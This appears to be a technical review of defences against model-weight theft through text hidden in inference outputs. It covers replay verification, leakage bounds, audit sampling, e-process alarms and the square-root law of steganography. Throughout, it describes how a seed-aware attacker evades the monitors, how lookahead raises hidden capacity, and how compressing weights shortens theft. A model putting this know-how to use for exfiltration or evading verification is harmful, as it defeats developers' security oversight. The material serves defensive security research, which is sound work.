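Information theorists have studied the same problem in computer memories with faulty cells. Suppose that 98 of 100 cells are stuck at random values, and that the writer knows which ones but the reader doesn't. They agree to store one bit as the parity of the whole block, meaning whether the number of ones is even or odd. The writer adds up the stuck values and sets the two working cells so that the parity matches the bit. The reader recovers the bit by counting the ones, without knowing which cells work.

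A writer who discovers the faults one cell at a time cannot do this, because the writer must set each working cell before knowing the values of the stuck cells after it, and any one of those can reverse the parity. The server in Theorem 5.2 is in the same position. Each later forced token is random, so the server cannot compensate for it in advance.

*Polar Codes are Optimal for Lossy Source Coding* (2009) gives the highest possible rate for a writer who knows all the faults beforehand, and constructs a code that approaches it. This maximum is the share of working cells, multiplied by 1 − *h*(*D*) if those cells also flip with probability *D*. With 2% of the cells working and no flips, it is 0.02 bits per cell, which equals *p* log₂ *q* for *q* = 2. So if the server can look ahead and the free positions are fixed, keeping the seed from the accomplice hardly slows the theft.

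Text is harder for the attacker to use than a memory, because a change at one free position alters the words that follow and moves the later free positions. The encoder therefore has to generate and compare alternative continuations. But even a little searching greatly increases capacity. Suppose the server and accomplice again use random labels, this time one bit for every possible 100-token passage, and the server tries permitted versions until one has the right label. It needs about two attempts on average and succeeds about 88% of the time. After allowing for the errors, this gives roughly 0.005 bits per token, about sixteen times the capacity without looking ahead.

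### What the conditions cost

The seed has to be longer than the response, which means just over a kilobyte for 500 tokens. A shorter seed would be a risk even if the encoder did not write it into the response, because an accomplice with unlimited computing power could try every seed and keep the one that fits the text. With a longer seed length, many seeds would fit equally well.

Logging a long seed takes little storage for one response, but at a billion responses a day the seeds would fill about a terabyte, as much as the answers themselves. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a trusted machine could use a secret key to expand a short seed into a long one, so the log would only need the short seed. The long seed contains no more true randomness than the short one, and the guarantee depends on the accomplice being unable to break the hash function. That seems a reasonable trade, since no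 real accomplice can try 2²⁵⁶ seeds.

Releasing the random numbers token by token is more disruptive. The server has to exchange messages with the trusted component 500 times for a 500-token response, and each exchange delays the next token. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) assumes a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, so the trusted components would have to supply random numbers for 400 million tokens every second. The server could combine the requests of a whole batch into one message. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the hashing takes little time compared with running the model, so the waiting may be the larger problem.

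The component also has to record each token and compare the finished response with its record. Otherwise, the server could commit to one token, read the next random number, and then restart with a different token. Each discarded attempt would reveal more of the upcoming random numbers. Speculative decoding creates a similar problem, because the server needs the random numbers for several proposed tokens before it has committed to the first.

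Theorem 5.3 avoids the constant exchange of messages, but the defender has to limit the attacker's search another way. Rinberg and colleagues propose requiring the server to send tokens at a minimum speed, which leaves less time to look for useful responses. That may not be enough if the attacker controls many GPUs and can explore different continuations in parallel. The defender could limit the search more directly by keeping the secret key on a trusted machine and counting how many random numbers the server requests. But two requests per token would already allow the search with 100-token passages, and the defender gains little over the direct count, which permits unlimited search.

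### How close an attacker can come

Rinberg and colleagues consider Theorem 5.1 tight in theory because of Hopper and colleagues' impossibility result, and expect a careful attacker to come close to the limit in practice. The limit 2^(*ℓr*) can still be much too high for a particular seed. In the false-alarm example, the threshold allows up to 2¹⁸ responses, but a seed with ten ambiguous positions has only 2¹⁰.

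They expect the other two limits to be looser, because the attacker in the model can pick any permitted token as often as it likes. An attacker who has to match the token frequencies of honest runs can leak less. For example, if honest runs pick one of two tokens 90% of the time, that attacker can leak only *h*(0.1) = 0.47 bits at that position instead of one.

Rinberg and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows how to design a good scheme for an accomplice who lacks the seed. This seems a weak reason for comfort, because codes for faulty memories make it possible to write for a reader who doesn't know the faults, and an attacker who can look ahead could try to adapt those codes to text.

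The capacity of 0.0003 bits per token for Theorem 5.2, on the other hand, could be too low. This figure is based on the assumption that forced positions produce both tokens equally often, which makes them as confusing as possible for the accomplice. If one of the two tokens instead appears at 99% of forced positions, the rare token is a much clearer signal, and the capacity rises about thirteenfold, to 0.004 bits per token. An attacker who used this would roughly double the rare token's frequency, so a warden that also compared frequencies might notice.

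Both theorems also assume that each position is free with the same probability, independently of the others. The honest replays by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues showed that real mismatches are more clustered than that. Differences in response length explain some of the clustering, but probably not all of it for Qwen3-32B. Its responses averaged about 447 tokens out of a maximum of 512, yet 21% of them had no mismatch, compared with about 9% if mismatches were evenly spread.

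Clustering has little effect on the average of *p* log₂ *q*, which grows in proportion to *p*. Clustering matters more when the server cannot look ahead, because the capacity then grows with the square of *p*. If 8% of positions are free in a quarter of the responses and none are free in the rest, the average is still 2%, but this capacity is four times as high as with an even spread. An accomplice who can recognise prompts that lead to many near-ties could send only those, and the limits for *p* = 0.08 would then apply.

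Adding up the limits for individual responses also requires the seeds to be independent. In an earlier version of the paper, Rinberg and colleagues also grant the attacker log₂ *M* bits for choosing which of *M* responses carry hidden data. For a billion responses this is about 30 bits in total, which is negligible compared with the size of the weights.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses about 0.1 bits per token as the leakage that remains under replay with recorded seeds. In the direct count with two permitted tokens, this corresponds to about 7% of positions being free (*p* ≈ 0.07). More reproducible inference would lower *p*. Each halving of *p* roughly halves the capacity of an attacker who can look ahead and cuts the capacity of one who can't to a quarter.

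## Measured leakage and the time needed to steal a model

To calculate a leakage rate from the theorems, a defender must know how many tokens the warden accepts at each position in real responses. Rinberg and colleagues measured this with 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Four open models answered each prompt in up to 500 tokens: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

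The models ran on vLLM with a fixed seed and a temperature of 1. Before drawing each token, the sampler kept the 50 tokens with the highest logits, and then only the most likely of these, up to a combined probability of 95%. The verifier replayed each response in a single pass and scored its tokens.

All the responses were honest. The researchers calculated how many bits an attacker could have sent while producing the same mix of safe, suspicious and dangerous tokens. The result doesn't depend on guessing which code the attacker would use.

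### Counting the bits

The calculation adds up the bits that each token can leak, given its class. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, a dangerous token can leak 17.2 bits, and a suspicious one can leak 3 bits when the rank limit is 8.

Suppose 10,000 honest tokens include one dangerous token, 50 suspicious ones and 690 safe ones with two admissible choices each, and the rest are forced. The dangerous token contributes 17.2 bits, the suspicious ones 150 and the safe ones 690. The total is 857 bits, or 0.086 bits per token, which is just under 0.5% of the dangerous token's 17.2 bits.

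Rinberg and colleagues repeated the calculation for many thresholds and noise settings, and kept the combinations with the best trade-off between leakage and false alarms. They left out any that classified 0.5% or more of the tokens as suspicious. Their headline result is that leakage on Qwen3-30B-A3B falls below 0.5% of the maximum.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 0.01% at this setting, but its list of contributions doesn't match. The abstract's figure is the one to use, because the researchers repeated it in their summary and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also cites the result as one in 10,000.

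This rate is the share of honest *tokens* that the warden classes as dangerous. If such tokens were spread evenly, about 5% of honest 500-token responses would contain one. A provider that serves 500 billion tokens a day would see up to 50 million tokens classed as dangerous daily. Tokens classed as suspicious don't count as false positives, although there may be fifty times as many. A defender who also investigated those would find two or three in an average response.

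The low rate depends on the rank limit, which moves most of the honest tokens with the worst likelihood scores into the suspicious class. The researchers tried limits of 1, 4 and 8, and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using a limit consistently gave a better trade-off than using none.

However, the sum leaves out the information an attacker can encode by choosing where to put the suspicious tokens. If 0.5% of tokens are suspicious, this choice can leak up to 0.045 bits per token, which would raise the total from 0.086 to about 0.13. The published percentage is therefore a good estimate of the leakage but not quite an upper bound.

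Rinberg and colleagues also tested longer prompts, of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, using 100 prompts from LongBench v2, a set of long-document tasks. They tested three of the four models, again with responses of up to 500 tokens. The trade-off got slightly worse as the prompts grew longer. They considered the effect minor, but AI agents can read far more than 12,000 tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues at those lengths.

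### A replication

Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, repeated the measurement with 150 prompts from the same collection, three random seeds and six models. On these ordinary prompts, the slowdown ranged from 146 to 254 times:

| Model | Leakage, bits per token | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.085 | 201 times |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.067 | 254 times |
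| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.068 | 252 times |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.093 | 186 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.119 | 146 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.070 | 248 times |

Kezins takes this as confirming the original claim that leakage falls by a factor of more than 200, and four of the six models support that. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the headline figure, did worst. It leaked 0.119 bits, which is 0.7% of the maximum, while the claim requires less than 0.5%. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since Rinberg and colleagues searched for the best combination and Kezins reports leakage at *s* = 1. Rinberg and colleagues also found that smaller models leaked slightly more, but the replication did not.

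The slowdown fell to between 60 and 118 times when the attacker also chose the prompts.

### What "200 times slower" means

The 200-fold slowdown is the maximum leakage per token, log₂ of the vocabulary size (17.2 bits), divided by the measured leakage (0.086 bits). The maximum assumes an attacker who can send any token at any position, which a perplexity filter would catch. An attacker who writes natural text can hide much less data, even without replay.

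Research on compressing chatbot answers gives an idea of how much less. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) also uses about 17 bits per token as the size of an uncompressed response, which it calls an upper bound because the figure treats every token as equally likely. A compressor that predicts which tokens are likely needs far fewer bits. If a compressor uses a distribution *Q* to predict text drawn from a distribution *P*, the average compressed size in bits is the *cross-entropy*, −Σ *P* log₂ *Q*. This is never lower than the entropy of *P*, so the compressed size is an upper estimate of the text's entropy.

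At roughly four characters, or 32 bits, per token, the compressed chatbot conversations, at 18% and 9% of their original size, take up 5.8 and 2.9 bits per token. The true entropy is probably lower, because a small outside model predicts a text less well than the model that wrote it. That entropy limits how much data a thief can hide in each token while matching the word frequencies of honest output.

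Brown and colleagues reach a similar number from published work on text steganography, which achieved up to 5 bits per word. At three words for every four tokens, this is 3.75 bits per token. The slowdown from replay depends heavily on which of these rates the defender compares it with:

| Attack without replay | Bits per token | Slowdown if replay allows 0.086 |
|---|---|---|
| Any token at any position | 17.2 | 200 times |
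| Text steganography at 5 bits per word | 3.75 | 44 times |
| Upper estimate of the entropy of chat text | 2.9 | 34 times |
| One hidden bit per token | 1 | 12 times |

A developer that already filters out gibberish should expect replay to slow a careful thief by a factor of perhaps 10 to 40. The absolute leakage rate is more useful for planning than this factor because it doesn't depend on what the attacker could have done without replay.

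### From bits per token to days

Rinberg and colleagues convert the percentage to time. Half a percent of a terabyte is 5 gigabytes, so a provider that sends out a terabyte of text per day would leak a terabyte-sized model in more than 200 days instead of one.

This conversion assumes that the terabyte of text is packed at about 17 bits per token. We can instead calculate the time from the leakage rate, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* rounds from 0.086 up to 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, the attacker needs 80 trillion tokens. At two bytes per token, this is 160 days of traffic, the same as in the game's 50-bit example. At four bytes per token, which is closer to the size of ordinary text, the theft takes 320 days.

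At the same leakage rate, the cluster of 200,000 GPUs in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* can hide 40 million bits per second if each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second. At that speed, a terabyte leaves in under three days.

| Traffic | Tokens per day | Hidden data per day | Time to send a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB per day, four bytes per token | 250 billion | 3.1 GB | 320 days |
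| 1 TB per day, two bytes per token | 500 billion | 6.25 GB | 160 days |
| 200,000 GPUs at full output | 35 trillion | 432 GB | 2.3 days |

The difference comes entirely from traffic volume. At two bytes per token, the cluster would send out about 69 terabytes of text per day rather than one terabyte.

That is a worst case, as the paper acknowledges, because it assumes that every GPU generates text at full speed and that the attacker controls all of it. The speed is realistic, since DeepSeek has reported about 14,800 tokens per second for a server with eight GPUs, or 1,850 per GPU. It is less certain that there would be enough demand to keep a cluster that busy. A reader of *Text compression can help secure model weights* started from Google's figure of about a quadrillion tokens processed per month in July 2025, assumed that a tenth of them were output, and calculated that all of Google's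 data centres together produced 7 terabytes of output per day. The reader guessed that this had grown sixteenfold by early 2026, to roughly 110 terabytes. On that estimate, one cluster running at full speed would produce more than half as much text as all of Google.

An intruder also has to get the responses to an accomplice. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could control at most 0.2% of a service's users before somebody noticed. If those accounts received 0.2% of the text, every time in the table would be 500 times longer. The theft would take about three years even from the large cluster, and more than two centuries from the provider with 500 billion tokens per day. Buying more text would be expensive, since 80 trillion tokens would cost $800 million at an assumed price of $10 per million. The times in the table apply to an attacker who can read most of the outgoing traffic, for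 example by tapping the network outside the data centre.

All of these figures are for text. Pictures, speech and video take up far more data, and Rinberg and colleagues did not test replay on them. Under the assumptions that gave Brown and colleagues' thief 6,000 days for an uncompressed model, richer output would shorten the theft sharply:

| What each account receives per day | Time to steal the model |
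|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours |

They suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and sound, so that the servers with its weights need to send only text. This wouldn't protect the weights of the image or video model.

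A defender can also try to shrink the text. In the most extreme method that Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested, a small model outside the protected servers drafts a response and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it for the large model to answer. The large model can reproduce the questions by simulating the small one, so only ten bits have to leave the servers. A billion such responses per day would total 1.25 gigabytes, so sending a terabyte would take 800 days even if the attacker controlled every bit.

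The method is not reliable enough to replace ordinary answers. Of the problems that the small model got wrong and a stronger model got right, the method corrected 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Some of that improvement came from giving the small model a chance to reconsider. On grade-school maths problems, the small model corrected 23% when the large model answered its questions and 19% when it answered them itself.

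### How small a stolen copy can be

These times are for a full terabyte, but a thief can compress the weights before sending them. Brown and colleagues measured their fourteenfold reduction against weights stored at 16 bits per parameter. Many providers already run their models at 8 or 4 bits, so compression would shrink those weights by a smaller factor. The reader who estimated Google's traffic put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters each, which is 1.5 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter or 3 terabytes at 8 bits.

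If a thief could compress a terabyte model to 1.15 bits per parameter, the level that worked for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the times at 0.1 hidden bits per token would be:

| Original storage format | Compressed size | At 500 billion tokens per day | From 200,000 GPUs at full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 72 GB | 12 days | 4 hours |
| 8 bits per parameter | 144 GB | 23 days | 8 hours |
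| 4 bits per parameter | 288 GB | 46 days | 16 hours |

Compression could thus cancel much of what the defender gains from replay, but it is unclear whether a frontier model would stay capable after being compressed that far. The 7-billion-parameter model lost much of its ability at 1.5 bits per parameter but did better with milder compression. After brief repair training, it scored 61.2% on MMLU at 2.26 bits and 65.5% at 3.01 bits, compared with 70.5% for the original. AQLM, an existing compression method, scored about the same at those two levels (60.3% and 65.6%), so the method designed for theft had a clear advantage only at the smallest size.

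The thief also has to compress the weights on the compromised server. This takes computing power and memory that a defender might notice, although a patient thief could compress the model in small pieces. Brown and colleagues do not count these resources in their estimates.

They also tried to make a model harder to compress. The compression method exploits patterns in the weights, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between rows of its weight matrices. This made the model only 3% to 10% harder to compress, which is little protection against a fourteenfold reduction.

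Another defence targets slow thefts. The developer regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can undo much of this by converting the pieces to a common form. Repairing a single converted layer took only tens of training steps, but repairing all the layers at once was much harder.

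## Random audits and the accumulation of evidence

A limit of 0.1 bits per token slows a thief only if each response the thief sends might be replayed. A developer could replay every response using roughly a tenth to a third as much computing power as the service itself, because prefill has 3 to 10 times the throughput of generation. Replaying a random sample would take much less, and it can work because stealing a terabyte requires a huge number of dishonest responses.

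### How many responses to replay

Suppose a share *p* of responses contain hidden data and the verifier picks *k* responses at random, in a way the attacker cannot predict. Each pick is honest with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* are honest with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of picking at least one dishonest response is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of responses are dishonest, about 460 randomly chosen responses will include at least one dishonest one with 99% probability. Collecting 100 dishonest responses with the same confidence takes 12,460 random picks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies the same calculation to a data centre's records. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one with 96% probability.

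The total volume of traffic does not appear in the formula, so 460 picks work as well for a billion responses as for a million. At a given replay rate, the chance of catching a thief depends on how many responses the thief needs. At 50 hidden bits per response, leaking a terabyte takes 160 billion responses, and a verifier that replays one response in a million would replay about 160,000 of them. But a thief could leak a 256-bit key in six responses, and even a verifier that replays one response in a thousand would miss all six more than 99% of the time.

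Sampling also works within a single computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly. These proofs take so long to produce that the prover is allowed to prove only part of the run. In a test with TinyLlama, a small open model, the prover split the run into 47 pieces, always proved two of them, and proved 5 of the other 45 at random. This took 22% as long as a full proof. If one of those 45 pieces is false, the chance of catching it is 5/45, or 11.1%. A prover who cheated this way in every response would still have a 99% chance of being caught within 40 responses.

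### Picking a dishonest response and recognising it

The formula assumes that the verifier recognises every dishonest response it picks. If replay detects only a share *d* of them, *p* becomes *pd*, so halving *d* doubles the number of picks required.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because between 41% and 87% of honest responses contain at least one mismatch, depending on the model. At 87%, a sample of 460 responses would include about 400 honest ones with mismatches and four or five dishonest ones.

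The verifier therefore has to judge whether mismatches are more frequent than they should be. For example, suppose some warning sign appears in 10% of honest responses and in every dishonest one. If 1% of responses are dishonest, the sign appears in 10.9% of the traffic. The table compares the number of picks needed to include one dishonest response with the number needed to tell the two frequencies apart, with a 1% chance of error in each direction:

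| Share of dishonest responses | Picks to include one, at 99% | Picks to notice the higher frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 2.4 million |

When the dishonest share falls by a factor of ten, the first number grows tenfold and the second about a hundredfold. A thief can therefore gain a lot by spreading the theft thinly.

### When auditing deters a thief

Audits can also discourage theft. An *inspection game* is a deterrence model of the kind introduced earlier, in which theft stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the thief's gain from success and *L* the loss if caught. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version in which an inspection catches a violator only some of the time. If *a* is the chance of an audit and *d* the chance that the audit detects the theft, the chance of being caught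 is *ad*, so *a* must exceed *G*/[*d*(*G* + *L*)] to deter theft. If *L* is four times *G*, audits that always detect theft deter it at a rate above 20%. Audits that detect half of all thefts require a rate above 40%. If audits detect only one theft in ten, the required rate is 200%, so even auditing every time would not deter theft.

In the only equilibrium of this game, both sides act at random. If nobody ever stole, the inspector could save money by not checking, and then theft would become worthwhile. A developer can avoid this cycle by committing to an audit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over time, and a violator who can count them. The violator may cheat several times, and later violations can be worth more than earlier ones. The paper's example is a country that diverts nuclear material and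 gains most when it has enough for a bomb. Stolen weights are similar, because the last pieces make the earlier ones usable. If the inspector can commit to the equilibrium strategy, the would-be violator obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A developer should therefore audit at a steady rate and never run out of audits.

Cryptographers have built the same reasoning into their definitions of security. They traditionally assumed that a dishonest party either follows the protocol while trying to learn more than it should, or may deviate from it in any way. Protocols designed for the second case are more secure but slower. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) proposes an intermediate case, the *covert adversary*, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught, as is often true of companies and governments.

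Their definition requires the honest parties to detect any attempt to cheat with at least some probability ε, called the *deterrence factor*. (This ε is unrelated to the attacker's advantage in the exfiltration game.) In one of their protocols, one party prepares ten sealed copies of a computation. The other opens and checks nine at random, then uses the tenth. A cheater who corrupts one copy succeeds only if that copy stays sealed, so ε is 9/10. By the calculation above, this deters anyone whose gain is less than nine times the possible loss. With two copies, ε is 1/2, which deters only those whose gain is less than the possible loss.

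The definition has to relate detection to how often the adversary cheats, because an adversary who cheats in 1% of runs can be caught in at most 1% of runs, however good the test is. The guarantee also does not undo a successful theft. Aumann and Lindell point out that a cheater who risks being caught may still learn the other party's secrets.

Weight theft takes many responses, which makes deterrence easier by giving random audits many chances to detect it. Even a thief who stood to gain a thousand times the possible loss would face near-certain discovery over 160 billion dishonest responses, if the verifier could recognise them. But discovery deters a thief only if it has consequences. Rinberg and colleagues compare random audits to the panopticon, an 18th-century prison design in which inmates cannot tell when the guard is watching. They suggest such audits work best where users have lasting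 identities, such as verified accounts. An intelligence service with disposable accounts may have little to lose.

Deterrence also fails if the thief can finish before anyone reacts. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, which is 100 megabytes per server for a one-terabyte model. At 17.2 bits per token and DeepSeek's speed of 14,800 tokens per second per server, this takes about 52 minutes. An audit would find the theft almost immediately, but a security team might not stop it in time. If the thief stays within 0.086 bits per token to avoid the alarm, the same theft takes about a week.

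### Combining weak evidence

The formula for finding a dishonest response also shows why a simple alarm fails. If each honest token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering it, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 10,000 tokens and 99% after 46,000, which is 100 responses of 460 tokens each. Reducing the chance per token delays the first false alarm but cannot prevent it if monitoring never stops.

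*Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Ker, 2007) describes the same problem for police who search a suspect's computer for hidden messages. If they test every picture on the disk, some will test positive even if the suspect is innocent, so they need to combine the results into one judgement about the whole collection. This is called *pooling*.

The best way to pool the pictures' scores depends on how the suspect spread the hidden data. If the police count the pictures with a positive score, a picture packed with hidden data counts no more than one with a trace, so the suspect should fill a few pictures and leave the others alone. If the police average the scores instead, the suspect gains nothing from concentrating or spreading the data. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, calls this a game without a "pure" solution, meaning neither side has one fixed strategy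 that is always best.

A developer can pool evidence in even more ways, because a thief might hide weights in every response to one customer, in the first token of responses to many customers, or in everything that one GPU produces. Rinberg and colleagues therefore do not recommend a single rule. They let each provider's security team decide what to pool and how long to keep accumulating evidence.

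### An alarm for unlimited monitoring

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a rule that limits the chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. The rule is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that works like the balance of a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the traffic is dishonest. If the traffic is honest, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the balance is unlikely ever to grow large. A large balance is therefore evidence against the server.

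The bets are on whole responses, because the tokens within a response depend on one another. For each response, the monitor records whether seven events occurred. The first is any mismatch. Each of the other six is a mismatch at a position where the scores of the top two tokens differed by at least a set threshold, ranging from about 0.04 to about 2.2. The thresholds are useful because rounding rarely explains a mismatch when the gap is wide.

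Before monitoring starts, the developer must estimate how often honest responses trigger each event. The researchers used 125 honest responses to set the thresholds and another 125 to count the events. Because the observed frequency could be too low by chance, they replaced it with a cautious upper limit, *q*. For example, if an event never occurs in 125 responses, its true rate could still be a few per cent, so *q* is about 5.6%. They chose the seven limits so that, with a probability of at least 99.5%, none is below the true rate of its event.

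After each response, the monitor updates the evidence for each event:

new evidence = old evidence × [1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)]

*A* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and *λ* is the size of the bet. The monitor sets *λ* using only earlier responses. The bet is zero unless the event has been occurring more often than *q*, in which case it grows with the excess, up to a cap that prevents any single response from reducing the evidence by more than half.

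Suppose *q* is 10% but the event has occurred in about half of the responses. The rule gives *λ* ≈ 4.4. Each response with the event multiplies the evidence by about 5, and each response without it multiplies the evidence by about 0.56. If the event really occurs 10% of the time, these factors average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.56, or about 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. If the event keeps occurring half the time, the evidence typically grows by a factor of about 1.67 per response.

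The monitor averages the evidence for the seven events and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair or unfavourable game ever turns one dollar into 200 is at most 1/200, or 0.5%. The calibration also has a 0.5% chance of setting some limit too low. The total probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1% over the monitor's whole life, even if someone checks it after every response.

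Averaging the evidence across events means the developer doesn't have to guess which event an attacker will affect. If only one event shows any evidence, that evidence has to reach 1,400 instead of 200, which takes about 14 responses instead of 10 in the example. Small excesses take much longer to detect. If the event occurred in 12% of responses instead of 50%, its evidence would take roughly 3,400 responses to reach 1,400.

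### What the alarm caught and missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the alarm on four models. For each setting, they drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses at random from the same 250 test responses. No honest stream set off the alarm, but every stream from the seed-blind attacker did, after a median of 6 to 14 responses depending on the model. This attacker leaked an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token.

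If the responses were about as long as the honest ones, the attacker would have leaked roughly 130 to 740 bits before the median alarm. That is a tiny fraction of a model's weights, but on three of the four models it exceeds the length of a 256-bit key.

The seed-aware attacker, who can imitate honest rounding more closely, was much harder to catch. The researchers tested this attacker at three leakage rates per model:

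| Model | Bits per token | Streams with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007, 0.018, 0.036 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010, 0.026, 0.047 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010, 0.024, 0.046 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007, 0.017, 0.030 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

On Qwen3-32B, the alarm took a median of 85 responses to catch the attacker at the middle rate and 30 at the highest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the attacker, even at a higher rate than one it always caught on Qwen3-32B. The two mixture-of-experts models produce more honest mismatches across wide gaps, which raises their limits and makes an attacker harder to detect. More reproducible inference would therefore help the defender by reducing the number of tokens the attacker can vary and by making the remaining variation easier to notice.

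The older alarm, which goes off at the first dangerous token, had flagged nearly every honest stream and missed the seed-blind attacker. On the same data, it was no more useful against the seed-aware attacker. It flagged many of that attacker's streams, but never a larger share than of the honest streams. At the lowest rate on Llama-3.2-3B, it flagged 63% of the attacker's streams and 98% of the honest ones.

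The new alarm can also work with random audits, since it only needs the responses that the verifier replays. If the verifier replays one response in a thousand, an alarm after nine replays means about 9,000 responses have gone out. At 0.18 bits per token, those responses would contain less than 100 kilobytes of hidden data. This assumes that every response in the stream is dishonest. If only one server in 10,000 is compromised and the monitor pools responses from all of them, honest traffic hides the excess.

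The developer could instead monitor each server separately. With 10,000 servers, the threshold would have to rise from 200 to 2 million to keep the same overall limit on false alarms, provided that one calibration is valid for all of them. Because evidence grows by multiplication, reaching the higher threshold would take only about 18 more responses per server in the example with a growth factor of 1.67.

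### A period known to be clean

The 1% limit depends on the calibration. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assume that the developer collects the calibration responses while the server is known to be uncompromised. If the attacker is already present during calibration, the monitor's baseline includes the attacker's mismatches, and the monitor detects only later changes.

The calibration also has to match the traffic that follows. The researchers assume that the mix of prompts, the model, the hardware, and the software all stay the same. If customers start asking for longer or more open-ended answers, honest mismatches may become more common and set off false alarms. A software update can do the same, so the developer would have to recalibrate after each one, which would require another clean period.

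An accomplice can also choose prompts to suit the attack. The limits hold on average over ordinary prompts, but not necessarily for each kind of prompt. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for each kind of traffic, which requires enough honest examples of each.

Their experiment probably made calibration easier than it would be in a real service, because they generated responses one at a time, so the batch size did not vary with customer demand. On a busy service, honest mismatches may be more common and less regular.

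### The square-root law

A fixed rate of leakage becomes easier to detect as traffic accumulates, because random variation grows more slowly than the traffic. Suppose a warning sign appears in 1% of honest responses. In a million responses, it appears about 10,000 times, give or take 100, so a thief might add 200 appearances without raising much suspicion. In 100 million responses, it appears about a million times, give or take 1,000, so the thief might add 2,000, which is only ten times as many in a hundred times the traffic.

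This is the *square-root law* of steganography. Ker proves it for a simple case in which the message is hidden in *n* independent bits of innocent data, called the cover. If the size of the hidden message grows faster than √*n*, a warden can eventually detect it with almost no errors. If it grows more slowly, every test eventually becomes little better than guessing. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the result to data in which each symbol depends on the one before. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments with images that closely agree with the law.

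If the square root law applied to language models, stealing the weights slowly would be infeasible. A provider that sends out 500 billion tokens a day produces about 180 trillion a year. The square root of that is 13.5 million, so at one bit each, a thief could covertly send about 1.7 megabytes a year. The exact amount depends on an unknown constant, and *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that it can also grow by a logarithmic factor when the channel has no noise. Here that factor would raise the total to about 80 megabytes, still a tiny fraction of a terabyte.

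However, the law applies only to imperfect hiding. A thief who matches the honest distribution exactly leaves no statistical evidence to accumulate, so the amount of hidden data can grow in proportion to the traffic. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) therefore advises taking the law with "a pinch of salt", since it depends on which hiding methods one considers realistic. Perfect hiding is unlikely in photographs because nobody knows their exact distribution, but a compromised inference server can imitate honest rounding by repeating the computation. It may still make small errors that could add up over billions of responses.

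The square-root law can also fail in the thief's favour when the defender calibrates the monitor on too few honest responses. In the calibration example, an event that never occurred in 125 honest responses received a limit of 5.6%. If the thief triggers it in 3% of responses, which is below the limit, the monitor will not accumulate lasting evidence, however long it runs. The thief can then leak data at a constant rate, so the total grows in proportion to the traffic. With 12,500 honest responses and still no occurrences, the limit would fall to about 0.06%. The developer therefore has to keep improving the calibration as traffic accumulates to benefit from the square-root law. Otherwise, it is safer to plan for leakage at a constant rate.

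### After an alarm

The strongest response is to block suspicious answers before they leave. The gateway holds each answer until the verifier has replayed it, and Rinberg and colleagues suggest regenerating answers that fail. This protects against fast thefts, but the verifier has to check every answer instead of a sample. Customers also have to wait for the check, which is awkward for chatbots that show their answers word by word. Even then, the thief can still leak data through answers that pass.

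A rate limit is less disruptive. The provider can reduce how much text a user or GPU may produce, in proportion to the number of suspicious tokens. Halving a server's output doubles the time a theft takes on that server. A thief could get around per-user limits by opening many accounts, so Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining these limits with identity checks.

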